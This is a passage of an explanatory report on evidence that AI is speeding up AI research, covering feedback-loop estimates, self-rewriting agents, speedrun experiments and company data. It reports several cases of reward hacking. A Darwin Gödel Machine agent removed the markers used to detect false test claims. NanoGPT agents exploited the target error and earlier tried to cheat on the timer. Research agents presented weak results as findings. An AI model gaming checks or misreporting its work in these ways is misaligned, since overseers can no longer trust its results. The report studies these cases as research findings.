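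Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. A constant advantage like this would not change the estimate of σ. But if AI researchers became steadily better at predicting large results from small tests, they could ease the bottleneck without any new chips.

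### From a return of 1 to a loop strength of 0.6

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated all three factors. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so the return to research is 1. The figure for effort is a compromise, because they know roughly how fast staff and chips have grown but not how much companies spend on each.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and count a rise of one-hundredth of a point as a 1 per cent gain. Across models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with a rise of about 0.065 points. They assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so it counts as a gain of about 6.5 per cent in capability.

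With a return of 1, the loop strength reaches one if each extra point on the index raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would alone have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 per cent to meet this condition.

Their estimate of the actual gain is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying the three factors gives

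1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

so progress would fade if all outside inputs stopped growing. For a loop strength of one over the same 16 points, staff would have needed to become about twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may not be quite the right distance. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result, which is 0.56 before rounding. Some of the alternative assumptions come from published estimates, and others are only illustrations.

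| Changed assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Research effort doubles each year | 0.89 |
| Research effort grows fivefold each year | 0.38 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff became four times as productive but supply only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
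| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Capability's response to efficiency is 4, not 6.5 | 0.35 |

The conclusion changes if algorithms improve more than about sevenfold a year, and one published estimate is tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5-fold for small models, which would put the loop far below the threshold.

The row about staff supplying a third of research effort is probably the most important correction. A fourfold gain for engineers raises total research effort fourfold only if their work is the only input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If staff contribute in proportion to their share of the cost, a fourfold gain for them raises research effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

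The correction could also be too severe, because better AI may help a laboratory choose its experiments and waste less computing power, and engineers may not count this as part of their own productivity.

Another method in the paper, which doesn't rely on surveys, treats one point on the index as equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the old quality. To get the gain in research effort, it multiplies this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which nobody outside the companies knows. Even at the top of the range, that share would have to be about half for one point to raise research effort by 15 per cent. At the bottom, spending everything on AI researchers would not quite be enough.

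### Whether the loop is getting stronger

The average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort has become more responsive to capability, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The early models could do almost no research, so even a large improvement in them did little to help a laboratory.

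They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI probably would not have increased that share so much unless it found the AI labour useful, but the starting share may have been tiny. The increase could also lower the estimated return to research. If AI labour makes research effort grow much faster than threefold a year while algorithms continue to improve at the old rate, the return is below 1.

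The loop could also weaken if AI uses up the easiest improvements or needs data that it cannot produce itself. The figure of 0.6 could therefore still rise or be close to a temporary peak. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They regard the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

The result is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, because the two figures describe different situations. Davidson and Houlden's estimate applies after AI has replaced all human researchers, when the other two factors multiply to one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has contributed so far. If both are right, the loop is too weak now but would pass the threshold on the way to full automation, provided that experiments did not become a bottleneck.

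### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Most of these models assume that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

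Acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Each condition has its own return, which must exceed one. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as given earlier. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025, and attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He then estimates how research work is spread between short and long tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, which gives a return of 3.45.

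The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 METR tasks, all of which had measured times and took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the figure to about 30 per cent. The longest measured task took 18.5 hours, while research projects often last months.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Acceleration occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

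The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so it doesn't cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. It may also be too pessimistic about an AI that chose research directions better than any person. It would count such an AI only as more efficient at that task, although better choices might improve the whole research programme.

### What records of human research leave out

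All these estimates assume that the past work of human researchers can be used to predict what AI researchers would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicit by combining people, AI and experiments into a single quantity of research effort, so that a unit of effort has the same effect on algorithms whatever its source.

AI researchers might differ from human researchers in ways that change the return. Suppose λ is 0.6 for people and the return is 1.2. If copies of one model duplicate each other's work so much that λ falls to 0.3, the return falls to 0.6, and progress fades instead of accelerating. But copies might also coordinate better than people because they can share everything they learn, which would raise the return. The historical data reveal only the ratio of λ to the difficulty of finding ideas, so they cannot show how a change in λ alone would affect progress.

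Automation could also expand the research workforce much faster than in the past. Leading companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year, but they could multiply automated researchers a thousandfold in a much shorter time. A value of σ estimated from gradual growth might not hold after such a jump. The training compute of leading models also grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period, so no one has observed rapid algorithmic progress without growth in computing power. Some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have depended on that growth.

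Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives the correct return only if algorithmic progress has settled to a constant rate. After a sudden hiring boom, the full effect on algorithms may take years to appear, so the ratio would at first understate the return.

Collecting the same statistics for more years would not solve these problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing and compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make the trial cheaper and test the kind of researcher that matters for recursive self-improvement. A company unwilling to run the trial could at least ask its managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

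## Experiments in which AI improves AI

Published experiments cover only parts of the feedback loop, whereas randomised trials inside AI companies would measure all of it. In most published experiments, an AI system changes a program or a training method, and a test scores the result. A higher score shows that AI can improve AI, but recursion also requires each gain to make the next one easier.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without being recursive. They call the part that revises this procedure the improver. In their account, recursion requires the improver to learn from earlier rounds and apply what it has gained to its own next revision. A direct test would give the original and improved improvers the same starting program and budget, then compare their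 gains. Few experiments make this comparison.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is designed to improve itself recursively. It changes its code only after proving, from axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal, that making the change now has a better expected result than leaving the code alone and searching further. The program that searches for proofs is part of that code, so a change can also speed up the search for later changes.

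Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that such proofs are far too hard to find for real software, so practical systems rely on tests.

STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the simplest experiments of this kind. A short program asks a language model for several better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. The researchers ran this program on its own source code, so it could rewrite itself but not change the model's weights. They scored each version by how well it improved solutions to other problems. With GPT-4, the program got better over a few rounds, and the gain carried over to new tasks. On one kind of logic puzzle, the original program's solutions scored 21 per cent and the rewritten program's scored 75 per cent. With the weaker GPT-3.5, rewriting made the program worse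 on average, so whether this process improves a system can depend on the model it uses.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues first described in 2025, applies the idea to coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. It keeps an archive of agents. In each round, an agent from the archive changes its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, compared with 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The language model stayed the same, and the gains came from changes such as better editing tools and trying several solutions before choosing one.

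The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, so the improver could not improve. It reached about 39 per cent on SWE-bench, 11 points below the full system. That gap is some of the best evidence so far that earlier gains made later ones easier, but one run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, which limited repeat runs. A version that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent reached only about 23 per cent. The archive, which people had designed, therefore seems to have mattered more than the recursion.

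In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem.

Two successors change how the system judges its agents. An agent with a high score does not always have the best descendants, so the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, lets the tests change with the agents, in limited periods that keep the standard fairly stable. This is closer to open-ended improvement, but it makes gains harder to interpret because a higher score could come from an easier test. Chen and colleagues find very few systems that rewrite their own standard of success without human review.

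Systems like these tend to level off. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the simplest methods, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops producing improvements after a few rounds. They conclude that no system in use has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. These findings fit what Ord expects of systems whose underlying model never changes.

### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

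AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on programs that matter to AI development. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve produced a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. It also made a matrix multiplication routine 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

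This is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, but its effect is small. If making the routine 23 per cent faster saved only 1 per cent of training time, the routine must have taken up about 5 per cent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. In its paper, DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months. It did not test whether earlier improvements helped a later AlphaEvolve find new ones faster.

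The savings in engineers' time may matter more. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve reduced the work of speeding up such a routine from months to days. Engineers can save this time on each new routine, but only if a computer can quickly check that the new version is correct and measure its speed.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

AlphaEvolve's successes do not show how its work compares with what people could have done for the same money. METR tried to make that comparison with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which entrants change the training code so that a small language model reaches a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. People did almost all of this work. METR (2026) found that only four of the first 77 records credited an AI agent, each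 time together with a person.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) estimates what the progress cost. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent to match the contributors' recollections. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

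This price applies only to records set since January 2025. Before that, a 1 per cent gain cost about $200, because most entrants were borrowing techniques that other researchers had already developed. METR estimates that the whole contest took 1,650 hours of work. The 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive cuts of 1 per cent, so each cut took less than five hours on average.

Surprisingly, the effort needed for a given speedup has hardly changed since January 2025, although training became about twice as fast. In Jones's equation, this would mean that β is close to zero and ideas are not getting harder to find. Even a small lasting contribution from AI would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of effort are too rough to rule out a moderate increase.

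METR then set six AI models to work on the 78th record, a training run of about 86 seconds. They could rewrite the training code, and each had five days and up to $10,000 for its own running costs and experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted gains half to three-fifths as large.

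METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The table shows how the horizon depends on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
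| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the highest figures are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour spent on the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had a minimal effect on the contest. The setup may have wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more efficient setup to achieve the same gains for less money, but probably not to raise the maximum gain.

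The agents typically made quick progress and then almost stopped. METR explains this by comparing an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The agent picks those apples faster than a person, but doubling the spending does not help it reach higher. If this is right, the gains do not build on one another, and harder improvements require a better model. Record 78 already included some changes by AI agents, so some of the easy improvements may have been made before the test began.

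The agents' improvements also had limited use beyond the speedrun. Its most valuable product is probably Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that a human contributor invented for the contest. Developers later used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The agents mostly adjusted settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models, although he praised GPT-5.5 for a better way of loading data.

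Some of the agents' changes exploited the specific target error that the model had to reach. One stopped updating part of the model when its error was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time but would fail if the target moved slightly. In earlier versions of the task, agents had tried to cheat more directly, so METR took control of the timer and the final test. METR also discarded runs that started from a November 2024 record, because Opus 4.7 recognised the contest and applied improvements that people had published after that date.

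### Why another test shows a 52-fold gain

Anthropic reports a much better result on a task that sounds almost the same. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

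Most of the difference comes from the starting code. A fourfold speed-up equals about 138 successive cuts of 1 per cent, so a person who achieves it in four to eight hours averages only two to three and a half minutes per cut. On the speedrun, the same percentage gain takes 16 hours, several hundred times as long. Anthropic's code evidently contains a lot of inefficiency, whereas contestants had already removed most of it from the 78th NanoGPT record. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on the room for improvement and does not represent a real-world training speed-up.

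The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The models advanced greatly in one year, although the size of the advance depends on the scale. Mythos Preview's speed-up was 17 times as large as Opus 4's, but 3.6 times as large when counted in successive cuts of 1 per cent. Newer models are therefore better at a task that forms part of AI research, but the test does not show that earlier speed-ups helped to produce those models.

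### Longer runs and newer models

METR's study left out several newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, has tested these models on another track of the speedrun. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target, and entrants may change only the optimiser (the method of updating the weights) and related settings. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports results from 153 runs. The starting point is 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600.

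| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Newer models clearly do better, so METR's figures probably understate what agents can do now. But the runs differ greatly in length, and after one day Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over roughly the next week. It kept improving for much longer than the agents in METR's test, but at a much slower pace.

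Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), shows how easily a series of results can resemble recursive improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude's best result fell from 3,100 steps in the first main session to 3,040 in the second and 2,930 in the third, which beat the human record of 2,990 at the time. Each session started from the previous session's notes, and the second improvement was nearly twice as large as the first.

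However, the growing gains came partly from human work. Human contestants had overtaken the agents before the third session, and the agents then built on the contestants' published methods. In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. The agents proposed many, but none improved on the baseline. They were good at combining and tuning known methods but made basic mistakes with unfamiliar ones. For example, they rejected a new optimiser before adjusting its learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

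Chen and colleagues describe a related pattern called "scientific amnesia", in which an agent's results improve from one series of experiments to the next, but the agent doesn't build up knowledge of how to do research. Such an agent could set many records without becoming a better researcher.

### Research without a fixed score

Combining known methods can produce large gains when a computer can score the results. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways of using a weak model to train a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

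The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also had many more working hours than the two researchers. Their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, so the 97 per cent is not a reliable measure of its practical value.

Much of AI research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had written both papers and submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but the findings were not yet online, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running costs and further credit for chips. It could choose its own methods and had to produce a paper, which the original authors graded.

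The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents proposed sensible ideas, close to those in the original papers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours left and had spent less than half of the $3,000, so a shortage of time or money was not the cause.

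These agents received useful criticism but did not know how to act on it. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended accepting their papers, and they identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Chen and colleagues regard the lack of a reliable judge as the main obstacle to self-improvement, but better checking would not have been enough here.

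The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw nearly all the same failures. AI-written papers have fared better with reviewers who did not know their origin. In 2025, one of three papers produced by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But such reviews depend partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

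Anthropic has a less demanding test of research judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Models' judgement seems to be improving, but this test covers only single steps, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed on whole projects.

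### People working with AI

People and AI still do most AI research together, and an agent that fails alone may greatly help a person who can direct it. METR tested this in ordinary software work in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

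The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and newcomers to a project might have gained more than these experts. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both results were compatible with a small slowdown.

METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This kind of trial may stop working as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will be willing to work without it.

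METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, and in the results, published in May 2026, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times. The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how wrong such reports can be. Its developers believed that AI had cut their time to 80 per cent of normal when it had risen to 119 per cent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the survey for an error of the same size would reduce its range to between 0.9 and 1.3 times. People may have become better judges since then, but nobody has yet run a trial that could show this.

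## Company records, measured progress and expert surveys

AI companies' records of their own work cover whole projects over several years, which no outside trial can match. But the companies also have reasons to present those records favorably. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors like a company whose product helps build its successor. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found in Anthropic's June essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

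### Shares of code and research

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracing is incomplete and automatic tools write some of the other lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

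The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code did not come from Claude, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, so the code not traced to Claude probably includes a lot of generated code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

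Writing more code does not necessarily speed up the next model. People still have to review much of the code, and Anthropic reports that review has become a bottleneck. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful to customers, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would not have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

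Anthropic's second measure uses a scale from Epoch AI and covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

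Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of it was at level 5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal documents, and its own models did the rating.

If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time. Claude's share cannot keep growing as it did between February and August, when it rose at least 26-fold. The writer Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the trend to near-complete automation by the end of 2027, but that assumes the last tasks are no harder to hand over than the first.

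OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so the "intern" still needs help with most tasks that would take a person a full working day.

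Success also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent in launching them and 25 per cent in writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that monitors a training run overnight spares a person from doing so, but it does not shorten the run.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. One in ten used at least $23,000 worth. These sums measure the amount of AI labour used in research, not the resulting progress.

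### How much faster staff think they work

The fourfold gain used in the loop-strength estimate was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The poll asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction sensibly excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

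By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a speedup of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

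Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less than that. If staff supply a third of research effort and computing power the rest, as in the correction to the loop-strength estimate, a twelvefold gain for staff raises total effort about 2.3-fold.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Someone who is only just willing to give up 40 per cent of the team expects the other 60 per cent, with agents, to achieve as much as the whole team without them. That implies agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are still opinions, and the alternative may have been weaker agents rather than none, but people probably answer more carefully when they have to say what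 they would give up than when they are asked for a multiple.

### Whether models are improving faster

The time staff save matters for recursive improvement only if models improve faster as a result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI fitted curves to this index and three other measures, using data from 2023 onwards, to test whether progress had sped up. It found strong evidence of acceleration, rather than a single straight-line trend, in three of the four.

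The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, when AI could do very little research, so recursion can hardly have caused this acceleration, which came from people finding a better method.

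METR's time horizon also seems to be growing faster than before. Anthropic says it now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which means it grows eightfold a year instead of about 3.3-fold. But Anthropic's three examples do not show a steady acceleration. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish either a slowdown or an acceleration.

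The newest models are too capable for this test to measure precisely. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which was close to the most it could measure without new tasks. A model with a true horizon of 100 hours might get much the same result, so the measure has become least informative as AI has begun to do a large part of the research.

Faster progress on any of these measures could also come from faster growth in spending. A tenfold increase in either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, according to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. The table shows what this implies for three hypothetical years.

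| | Growth in training compute | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 17 |
| Investment speeds up | 14-fold | 3-fold | 24 |
| AI speeds up research | 4.5-fold | 9-fold | 24 |

The second and third years look the same in the index. Spending has this effect only if it grows by a larger percentage than before, since steady growth of 4.5-fold a year gives a straight line. Investment could grow this fast for only a year or two, because each further year of 14-fold growth needs 14 times as many chips, or much better ones.

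This was a real possibility in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that this was a single model, and that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the jump. Anthropic might not be able to repeat that increase. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Settling the question required knowing how much computing power had gone into each model.

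### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team did see those records while working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about 15 people and examined unreleased data on training compute, staffing and models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

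The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The next table compares METR's results with an earlier figure from Anthropic. The figures in the first two rows and the last row come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the other two come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
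|---|---|
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October make it much harder to argue that the pace of progress has not changed apart from a single step up at Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

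The lower figure for all developers does not fit the conclusion well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would count against a doubling. Lower scores for older models would also mean that part of the doubling was Anthropic catching up.

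METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the explanation Todd had raised, did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

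The index may also be misleading because its tasks have answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at such tasks than at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, and said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other developers "a roadmap". That is a reasonable motive, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement to an unusual degree. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates,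 which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own, and it could disclose that it had seen evidence it was not allowed to describe.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration.

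The two positions are closer than they sound, because METR's central figures also imply that AI alone has not quite doubled the pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. But METR's margin of error easily includes a doubling.

### One speed-up or the first of many

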